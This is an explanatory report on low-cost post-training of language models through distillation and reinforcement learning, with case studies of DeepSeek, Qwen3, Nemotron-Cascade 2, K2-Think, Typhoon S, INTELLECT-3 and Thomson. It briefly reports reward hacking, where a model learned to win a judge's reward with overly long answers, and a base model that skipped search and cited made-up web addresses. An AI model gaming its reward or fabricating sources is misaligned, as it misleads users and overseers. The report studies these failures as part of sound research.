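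Two differences between the methods probably explain most of the result. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model produces, and a 32-billion-parameter base model seldom writes a long solution in which it catches its own errors. R1's much larger base model had already produced such solutions, and the student could copy them. Imitation also provides far more information per example, because the student gets a target for each of the 6,000 tokens in a teacher's solution, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt of that length.

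The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the distilled model also trained on about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, and the reinforcement learning run started from the raw base model, without the cold start that DeepSeek gave R1. The experiment shows that imitation beat pure reinforcement learning at this size, but not how much reinforcement learning would add after imitation. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

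### On-policy distillation

Researchers call DeepSeek's method off-policy distillation because the student learns from text that it did not generate. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, describes the main drawback, which is that the student trains only on situations its teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice in recovering, and the errors build up over a long answer.

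On-policy distillation lets the student write and uses the teacher as a marker:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher processes the attempt and calculates, for each token, how probable it would have considered that token at that point. This takes one pass through the teacher, which writes nothing itself.
3. The developer compares the teacher's probability for each token with the student's.
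4. The update makes tokens that the teacher rated higher more probable, and tokens that it rated lower less probable. The student then writes new attempts.

For a prompt x and a token yₜ that follows the tokens y₍<ₜ₎, the advantage is

aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gives it 6 per cent, the advantage is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gives 20 per cent and the teacher 50, the advantage is about +0.9. It is zero when the two agree. The rest of the training code can stay the same as for reinforcement learning, with aₜ replacing the single advantage that GRPO gives a whole rollout.

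In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text.

On-policy distillation needs no answer key and can learn from unfinished attempts. But it needs the teacher's probability for every token, which companies that sell only text answers don't supply, so the teacher is normally an open-weight or in-house model. The student must also already be able to write something close to the teacher's solutions, so developers usually fine-tune it on teacher-written examples first. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher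 must have abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher test score. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on stored student attempts often works better than generating fresh ones throughout, so developers may be able to generate fewer.

### How much computing it saves

Alibaba used both off-policy and on-policy distillation to train the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, with the two largest models as teachers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same off-policy distilled version of the model and used only mathematics and code questions. Pass@64, shown in brackets, is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

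| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not stated |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation used a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning did and gave higher scores. Alibaba stresses that distillation also raised pass@64, which reinforcement learning left unchanged, and takes this as a sign that the student could now solve problems it couldn't before. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to one more problem in each year's exam.

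Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with Alibaba's published models. It fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base on 400,000 examples written by another Qwen model, and the result scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70 per cent with more fine-tuning would have taken about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The factor is 9 if the examples already exist and 30 if the teacher has to write them.

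Thinking Machines extrapolated the two-million-example comparison from the earlier trend instead of running it, and took the compute figure for reinforcement learning from Alibaba's report. As the teacher, it used Qwen3-8B, the finished assistant that Alibaba had made from the same base, because it worked slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore used little compute to recover much of what Alibaba's post-training had already achieved. Qwen3-8B scores 76 per cent on AIME 2024, six points more than the new student.

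### Nemotron-Cascade 2

Developers can also distil from several versions of their own model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) took the pretrained base of the company's small model Nemotron-3-Nano and gave it entirely new post-training. The base has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

The team began with off-policy distillation, using more than 25 million examples. Most of the answers came from other companies' open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen3 models. The team then applied reinforcement learning in stages, first on instruction-following, then on science questions and tool use. Training on one kind of task tends to weaken a model's skill at another, so the team next used on-policy distillation to restore the lost skills.

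This distillation step used three teachers, all earlier or alternative versions of the same model. The mathematics teacher was the model immediately after fine-tuning. The second had been trained on human preferences, and the third had just completed the first two stages of reinforcement learning. The team sent each prompt to the teacher for its field. On a test of difficult user requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of reinforcement learning from human preferences raised it to 80.7. The team then applied more reinforcement learning on long documents, contest programming and software repair.

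The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. Only one other open-weight model had reached gold level in both Olympiads, and it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Nvidia ran the tests itself, and a co-author who had won an Olympiad gold medal graded most of the mathematics answers.

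The medals also relied on a great deal of computation when answering. For mathematical proofs, the standard procedure generated 128 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best over up to eight rounds. In the informatics olympiad, the model could write 40 programs per round for 50 rounds on a subtask, and in the ICPC it wrote up to 1,000 solutions per problem. These results show what the model can find with extensive search, rather than what a user gets in one reply.

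Ordinary benchmarks are a better measure of its general ability. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is an Alibaba model of similar size with the same number of active parameters.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, contest programming | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 84.6 | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 78.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
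| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.0 | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 |

The two Nemotron models share a base, so the differences between them come from post-training, which added 19 points in contest programming but only 1.5 on MMLU-Pro. Yang and colleagues conclude that they need pretraining that includes more knowledge, and more reinforcement learning on tasks that involve acting over many steps. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is strong evidence that a small base can excel at mathematics and contest programming. But it trailed even another small model on knowledge and practical work, so it was not near the frontier in every area.

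### What the student does not get

None of DeepSeek's six distilled models matched R1 on any of the reasoning tests in its comparison. A model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Nemotron-Cascade 2 came closest to an exception. It trained on contest programming examples written by GPT-OSS-120B and matched that model's estimated Codeforces rating of 2320. But it also went through further reinforcement learning on 3,500 problems, a set that excluded those GPT-OSS-120B solved every time. Surpassing a teacher seems to require this kind of reinforcement learning, on hard problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

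Distillation transfers knowledge less readily than reasoning. DeepSeek's students all trained on the same examples, and the smallest scored 84 per cent on MATH-500, about ten points below the 32-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same two models scored 45 and 88 per cent, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The examples taught a way of working through problems, but each student's factual knowledge still depended mostly on its base model. Thinking Machines, citing earlier research, warns that a student may pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

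The distilled models were also narrower than their mathematics scores suggest. Alibaba compared the 32-billion-parameter version with QwQ-32B, its own later reasoning model of the same size. The distilled model trailed by seven points on AIME 2024 but by 20 on AIME 2025, which was held after the distilled model's release. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, it scored 60.8 and QwQ-32B scored 89.5.

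The low price of distillation also excludes the cost of training the teacher model. Alibaba's 1,800 GPU-hours do not include the teachers' pretraining or their four stages of post-training, and DeepSeek's examples came from a model whose base cost more than $5 million in computing. A developer who downloads a teacher or its answers avoids these costs, but can keep improving its models this way only as long as others pay to train teachers and publish the results.

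### The dispute over American models

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight bases. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If Chinese companies improved their models this way, a country that downloads a Chinese base also depends on American frontier spending.

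Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, shows that the practice is widespread and often public. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

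American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents don't resolve the disagreement, because they describe individual projects and do not measure how much the leading Chinese base models gained from the outputs of American models. The R1 distillations make a large effect plausible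 in mathematics and code, where a few hundred thousand good solutions can greatly improve a model, but less plausible in broad knowledge, which the student models acquired mostly in their own pretraining.

Prominent American developers also depend on Chinese labs and now build products on their open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The dispute matters to small developers elsewhere because, if the US official is right, cutting Chinese companies off from American outputs would noticeably slow the open-weight releases that the low-compute route relies on.

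## K2-Think and Typhoon S: post-training in the UAE and Thailand

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had used the same base for its 32-billion-parameter distillation. MBZUAI (2025) announced that K2-Think outperformed flagship reasoning models twenty times its size. If so, it would be strong evidence for the low-compute route. In January 2026, the Thai company SCB 10X released Typhoon S, which consists of two much smaller models, a general assistant for Thai users and a model that can answer questions about Thai law.

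### What each part of K2-Think added

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes six components: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a planning step, a choice among three answers, speculative decoding and specialised chips. Only the first two change the model itself.

MBZUAI's fine-tuning was a form of distillation that used AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions from another 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly during the first half of a pass through the data, then levelled off at about 79 per cent.

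The team used GRPO for reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. For comparison, it also ran the same recipe directly on the Qwen base model. That run gained nearly 40 percentage points on AIME 2024, while the run from the fine-tuned model gained only about 5, but the base model started so low that it still finished far behind. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore reflect a weak starting point. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning also leaves a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning, since their run from the fine-tuned model soon levelled off and sometimes got worse.

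To save computation, the team capped answers at 16,000 tokens early in reinforcement learning, then restored the 32,000-token limit used in fine-tuning. Even after prolonged training, the model did not recover the accuracy it had before reinforcement learning began.

The planning step and the choice among three answers happen after training, when a user asks a question. A separate language model first writes a short plan, which K2-Think receives with the question. K2-Think then writes three answers, and another language model compares them in pairs to pick the best. The team tested both steps on four sets of competition problems, including problems from HMMT (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students) and the hardest problems in Omni-MATH (an olympiad collection).

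| Test (scores in per cent) | After fine-tuning | After RL | RL + plan | RL + best of three | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | not stated | 66.5 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Omni-MATH, hardest problems | not stated | 56.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

On the two AIME tests, choosing among three answers produced almost all of the final gain, and adding a plan made no real difference. On HMMT, the two steps together gained seven points, more than either gained alone. Cheng and colleagues point out that the plan made K2-Think's answers 2 to 12 per cent shorter, but they count only the final answer, not the two others that the system writes and discards.

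The last two components affect only speed. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Cerebras, an American chip company, supplied processors that run K2-Think at about 2,000 tokens per second, ten times the usual rate on a cloud service. At that speed, a 32,000-token answer takes 16 seconds instead of 160.

G42 provided the computing infrastructure, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how much compute the training took. K2-Think therefore can't show whether the added training took little compute.

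### The critique from ETH Zurich

In *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab challenged K2-Think's results. They objected to overlap between the training and test data, help from an outside model, and uneven comparisons with other systems. The K2-Think paper's own figures support much of their criticism of the outside help and the comparisons.

K2-Think's headline score is 68.0%, the share of correct answers across all 263 competition problems. That is ahead of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B at 67.2% and DeepSeek V3.1 at 64.4%. But K2-Think had three attempts per problem and help from language models that the paper does not name, while the other two had one attempt and no help. The same formula gives 63.6% for K2-Think's trained model without these aids, which is below both larger models and below the 65.8% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, an Nvidia model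 of the same size as K2-Think.

The formula also favours K2-Think because Omni-MATH supplies 173 of the 263 problems and so accounts for two-thirds of the score. On the other 90 problems, the full K2-Think system averages 81.9 per cent, below GPT-OSS 120B at 85.4 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 86.0.

Other comparisons are unclear or wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 at high reasoning effort but do not say which setting they used for the GPT-OSS models, whose effort is also adjustable. They write that K2-Think significantly outperforms the smaller GPT-OSS 20B at contest programming, and they quote a LiveCodeBench score of 42.2 for GPT-OSS 20B. But their results table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.2, nine points above K2-Think.

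The overlap matters most for Omni-MATH, because of its weight in the headline score. Cheng and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper for how the team removed duplicates and filtered the reinforcement learning problems. Using newer competitions only partly addresses the concern about overlap. AIME 2025 and HMMT took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released the base model but before the May and June papers behind K2-Think's two training datasets.

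MBZUAI came closest to replying to the critique in *K2 Think V2* (2026), its paper on the next version of the model. The paper does not mention the critique, but it lists the removal of benchmark questions among the improvements to the reinforcement learning data, which suggests that the earlier data had needed more cleaning. The new version's published scores are also averages of single attempts.

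K2-Think remains a good mathematics model for its size. On its own, it averaged 76.8 per cent on the 90 AIME and HMMT problems, while the original DeepSeek-R1, with about twenty times as many parameters, averaged 62.2. Outside mathematics, it was well behind the best models of September 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, the full system scored 10 per cent and GPT-5 scored 29.

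### K2 Think V2 and the move to a domestic base

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models built K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, on its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, rather than on a Chinese base. The institute pretrained K2-V2 from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, according to the K2 Team's technical report, *K2-V2* (2025). By the rule of thumb for training computation, this required roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about one and a half times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. K2-V2 has fewer parameters in total than DeepSeek-V3, but it uses all 70 billion for every token.

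AI CERTs, citing the Financial Times, reports that K2 Think V2 needed fewer than 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and that MBZUAI has not disclosed how many hours they ran. If that count includes the chips used to pretrain the base model, pretraining would have taken about two and a half months on 2,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. MBZUAI could therefore pretrain a large model on a modest cluster, as DeepSeek had done.

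The reinforcement learning lasted about 200 steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 steps with answers of up to 64,000, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. The team removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model and raised the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes rollouts more varied. Each step used a batch of 256. Even if that meant 256 problems with 16 full-length attempts at each, the run would have used well under one per cent of the base model's pretraining compute.

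The table combines scores from IFM's *K2 Think V2* model card and the K2-Think paper. MBZUAI ran both sets of tests, but months apart and with different limits on answer length, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, full system | 32B | 81.2 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 10.0 |
| K2 Think V2 | 70B | 90.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 9.5 |
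| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 32B | 82.7 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120B | 84.6 | 81.9 | 77.0 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | not disclosed | 92.2 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 28.6 |

K2 Think V2 came close to GPT-5 on AIME 2025, five months after GPT-5's release. It scored barely higher than K2-Think on the science and expert questions, despite having twice as many parameters, and lower than both of the other open models. It had most of its science ability before reinforcement learning. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) reports that K2-V2 scored 55.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond at the end of continued pretraining and 69.3 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added fewer than four points.

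Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found a broader benefit from the reinforcement learning. MBZUAI reports that the training raised K2-V2's overall index score by four points and its long-document reasoning score from 33 to 53 per cent. On a test of factual questions, the hallucination rate fell from 89 to 52 per cent. MBZUAI acknowledges that it has not yet trained the model to use tools for longer tasks.

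MBZUAI built its own base model more for control than for test scores. In a December 2025 post, *K2-V2*, it observes that almost all the open-weight models that developers build on now come from China. Developers do not know what data or methods went into these models, so they cannot reproduce, audit or fully trust them. The K2 Team adds that reinforcement learning gives very different results on different bases, probably because of what was in their pretraining data, and that a team that can see the data can trace the cause. Such a team can also mix old data into later training so that the model doesn't lose existing skills.

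MBZUAI calls the result "fully sovereign", although it depends on foreign companies for data and hardware. The pretraining data includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers generated by a model from the French company Mistral, and the reinforcement learning data includes science questions from an Nvidia dataset. The chips come from Nvidia and Cerebras.

The institute has continued to pretrain its own models. In September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion parameters, together with their training data and code. The model card *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* shows an early-stage version of the 32-billion-parameter model trailing Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B by 82.3 to 90.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond and by 36.6 to 79.8 on Terminal-Bench. A team free to start from Qwen would begin well ahead of where MBZUAI's own model was at that stage.

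K2-Think supports the premise that others have already paid for the expensive work, since most of its ability came from a free base model and free worked solutions. It was near the frontier only in competition mathematics. It provides no evidence that the method can be repeated with successive foreign base models, because MBZUAI stopped using them after one generation.

### Typhoon S: a Thai assistant

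Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai limited themselves to eight H100 chips for less than a week. They built their assistant on ThaiLLM-8B, which a Thai project had made by continuing to pretrain Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 64 billion tokens of Thai text.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the 340,000 examples described earlier, of which only 40,000 were in Thai. The second was on-policy distillation on 160,000 examples, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. A quarter of the training steps used text the student had just generated, and the rest used stored examples, which take less compute because no new text has to be generated. To fit both models on eight H100s, the developers moved whichever one was idle into ordinary computer memory. The whole process took about two days, or roughly 400 GPU-hours.

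The developers tested the stages separately on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. One test measured whether the model could write the everyday mix of Thai and English without using other scripts. The model scored 65 after fine-tuning and 93 after distillation. Without the Thai examples, it scored 34 after fine-tuning. A fairly small amount of local data greatly improved the model's use of the language. It did little for knowledge, and scores on the knowledge tests stayed close to their level after fine-tuning.

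The finished 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 71.2 on tests of Thai chat, language mixing, instruction-following, local knowledge and online research, while Alibaba's assistant of the same size, Qwen3-8B, averaged 66.7. But two days of post-training did not reproduce Qwen3-8B's general abilities. The Thai model scored 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-8B scored 63, and 31 on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-8B scored 41.

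### Teaching Thai law during reinforcement learning

The legal model started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Reinforcement learning alone has an obvious weakness in this field, because a model that has never learned a Thai statute is unlikely to produce it in any rollout. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai therefore combined GRPO with ordinary next-token training on legal passages, a method they call Injected Knowledge GRPO, or InK-GRPO. At each step, training lowers the loss

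L = L_GRPO + λ × b × L_text

Here L_GRPO is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and L_text is the model's error in predicting the legal passages. At each step, b is randomly set to 1 with a probability of 60 per cent and to 0 otherwise, so the model trains on legal text in about three steps out of five. The weight λ is 0.1, which gives L_text a tenth of the weight of the reinforcement learning loss in those steps.

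The passages contain the law needed to answer the training questions, but not the questions themselves. Training on question-and-answer pairs instead gave a smaller gain, perhaps because it narrowed the model's range of responses and left less for reinforcement learning to explore.

Legal answers are too varied for a simple automatic check, so OpenAI's GPT-5 nano compared each one with a reference answer and marked it wrong, partly right or right. In earlier trials with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the model being trained learned to earn reward by writing overly long answers. Switching to a judge that reasons before marking reduced the problem.

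The developers also trained versions that could search a collection of Thai legal documents and open the results. Reinforcement learning covered the whole sequence of searching, reading and reasoning, with a reward only for the final answer. They trained the models on part of NitiBench, a set of Thai legal questions, and tested them on a separate sample from it.

| Model (accuracy in per cent) | No documents | With document search |
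|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 5.9 | 46.1 |
| After GRPO | 15.8 | 73.7 |
| After InK-GRPO | 19.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.8 | 75.3 |

Access to the documents made the largest difference, adding 40 points before any training. Reinforcement learning with search added about 28 more, and the legal text added about four. GPT-5 with OpenAI's built-in web search scored only 38.1, so having the right documents mattered more than having a stronger model. The Thai model's lead over GPT-5 with the same tools could easily be due to chance, since the percentages imply that it answered only ten more of 373 questions correctly.

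This is still an impressive result for a model trained for one day on four H100s. Its average on general tests stayed slightly above the original model's, so the legal training did not noticeably damage its other skills. On MIRAGE-Bench, which draws on Wikipedia, a version that was trained for that test and worked without documents improved from 17.7 to 22.6 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 53.9 per cent. The small amount of added text did not make up for the small model's lack of general knowledge.

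The final training runs for the Thai assistant and the legal model took about 500 H100-hours in total. At $2 an hour, the rate assumed for DeepSeek-R1, they would cost roughly $1,000, excluding experiments, data preparation and fees for the judge. Typhoon S is good evidence that added training can be cheap, at least for small models. It also shows how much such a project can depend on other developers' work, since Alibaba supplied the original bases, the teacher and the model that wrote the Thai training answers. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai asked which post-training strategy could make a model competitive with frontier models using an academic laboratory's resources. Their legal model roughly matched GPT-5 on one benchmark when both could search the documents, but the general assistant trailed even Qwen3-8B in programming and science.

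SCB 10X could repeat its own training on a newer base in a few days, but someone would first have to continue that base's pretraining in Thai. By the rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 billion tokens takes about 2,200 H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, more than four times as much as SCB 10X's two final runs combined.

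## INTELLECT-3 and Thomson: further training on a few hundred GPUs

Typhoon S needed only a few chips because its models were small. Two other projects used a few hundred chips on much larger base models. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-3 in late 2025 after training it from a 106-billion-parameter Chinese base. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters published Thomson, developed with Imperial College London. The larger version was trained from a 397-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Both teams wanted broad ability as well as strength in particular fields, so their results are a more direct test of the low-compute route than a national-language assistant can be.

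### How Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that uses 12 billion of its parameters for each token. The training, including several test runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. If the chips ran the whole time, that is about 737,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's published total for R1 is a fifth of that, but it leaves out test runs. Prime Intellect had also spent the previous six months on ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes.

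The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about six million examples containing 217 billion tokens, fifty times as many as DeepSeek used for its R1 distillations. The two main sources were public collections of solutions written by an updated version of R1, so this stage was largely distillation. By the rule of thumb for training computation, it would have taken about 11,000 H200-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, or roughly a day on the whole cluster. A smaller round of fine-tuning then taught the model to use tools and keep track of long tasks.

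For reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect assembled problems in six fields, many of them from public datasets:

| Field | Problems | How the result earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Rules compare the final answer with the known one |
| Programming | 8,600 | The program must pass up to 15 tests |
| Science | 29,300 | Rules and a language model check the answer |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | A separate checker for each of 29 kinds of puzzle |
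| Web research | 2,200 | The final answer must be correct |
| Software repair | Over 20,000 prepared code projects | The project's own tests must pass |

The rules sometimes marked correct mathematics answers wrong, so a 7-billion-parameter judge model rechecked every answer they rejected. Prime Intellect also stopped using any problem that the model solved on all 16 attempts.

Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, each up to 65,536 tokens long. To keep chips from waiting for the slowest rollouts, Prime Intellect gave 352 chips to writing rollouts and 128 to updating the model. Whenever a group of rollouts finished, the system started another in its place. When new weights were ready, it loaded them partway through unfinished rollouts, so successive versions of the model could write parts of one answer. A step took about 25 minutes, and more than twice as long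 without these mid-rollout updates.

Even so, each step used 200 GPU-hours, or almost three minutes of GPU time per rollout. R1-Zero used a little over a minute per rollout, although its base model has three times as many active parameters.

Splitting the work between two sets of chips caused a new problem. The software that writes rollouts and the software that updates the model can give the same token different probabilities, even when both have identical weights. These differences can build up until a run collapses after several days. For each token, Prime Intellect calculated

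k = π_train / π_infer

where π_train is the token's probability according to the updating software and π_infer is its probability when the model wrote it. If k was between 0.5 and 5, the update multiplied the rollout's advantage by k. Outside that range, it ignored the token. A token that had a 2 per cent probability during writing and 12 per cent during the update would have a k of 6 and drop out.

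### INTELLECT-3 against Z.ai's own model

Z.ai had post-trained the same base itself and released the result as GLM-4.5-Air. Prime Intellect tested both models, along with Z.ai's larger GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
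| LiveCodeBench | 61.5 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests, so a start-up was able to train this base model to higher scores than its own developer had. The gains were six to eight points in mathematics and programming, and about one point on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

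INTELLECT-3's eight-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, is surprising, since Nvidia's post-training of Nemotron-Cascade 2 added only 1.5 points on the same test. Some of the difference may come from how Prime Intellect ran the models. For example, it measured OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at 77.7 per cent on AIME 2025, while MBZUAI measured 84.6. That 6.9-point gap is larger than INTELLECT-3's lead over GLM-4.5-Air on the same exam.

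The results table has no scores for the raw base model or for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the borrowed solutions and how much from reinforcement learning. Some indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning helped. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, while the version of R1 that wrote its training solutions scored 83.2, and imitation alone is unlikely to produce that lead. Senghaas and colleagues also report that scores were generally still rising when the run ended, and they expect more reinforcement learning to help.

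INTELLECT-3 looks weaker when compared with frontier models. In MBZUAI's tests, GPT-5 had scored about 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 14 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. None of the six tests covers web research or software repair, although INTELLECT-3 was trained on both.

Prime Intellect published the training software and problem sets along with the model. Another team with a small cluster can reuse them and avoid part of the development cost.

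### Thomson's stages

Thomson Reuters chose a harder starting point, Qwen3.5-397B. The model was already a reasoning assistant, so further training could damage skills that Alibaba had spent heavily to create. The company also trained a smaller Thomson from Qwen3.6-35B in much the same way, and released only the smaller model's weights. The work involved up to three dozen engineers and scientists and used at most 368 B200 chips at a time.

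The first stage changed how the model responds to politically disputed questions. The researchers recorded its internal activations on sensitive prompts and on neutral ones. The average difference between the two gave a direction, v, associated with the unwanted behaviour. They then edited each chosen weight matrix W so that

vᵀW_new = (1 − λ) vᵀW_old

which removes a fraction λ of that direction from the matrix's output. Many edits satisfy this equation. The researchers chose one that put most of the change where it was least likely to affect other answers.

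A short round of direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answers followed a public constitution for AI models. The resulting separate model, Snowdon, took only 210 GPU-hours. It gained roughly 75 points out of 100 on a test of contested geopolitical topics.

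The next stage was continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, which the data company DatologyAI selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third was Thomson Reuters' own material, such as news, legal guidance and case law. Another third was rewritten versions of that material, such as a court opinion on prison transfers turned into a case study with questions and answers. The last third was general text, mathematics and code, included to preserve the model's existing skills.

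Continued pretraining taught the model law but eroded what it had learned in post-training. Chen and colleagues tried gentler methods, including lower learning rates, shorter runs and LoRA. Each preserved more of the old skills but taught correspondingly less law, and after post-training none was better than skipping this stage altogether. What worked was to train hard and then average the new weights with the old ones:

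θ_merged = w × θ_after + (1 − w) × θ_before

A small w kept most of the original model. After the same amount of post-training, the merged model was better at both legal and general tasks than one without continued pretraining.

Two more rounds of DPO prepared the model for reinforcement learning and were partly aimed at a serious fault in the base model, Qwen3.5. When Qwen3.5 had search tools and a question that required research, it answered without searching 81 per cent of the time, typically citing about seven made-up web addresses. After the first round, the rate was 14 per cent.

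### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

Like the Thai legal model, Thomson needed a language model to judge most of its answers. Lawyers and other experts wrote questions and listed what a good answer should contain, and the judge model marked each answer against the list. Reinforcement learning combined these marks with rewards for things that can be checked directly, such as whether a cited case exists.

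The training algorithm, GSPO, compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does. It replaces GRPO's probability ratio with

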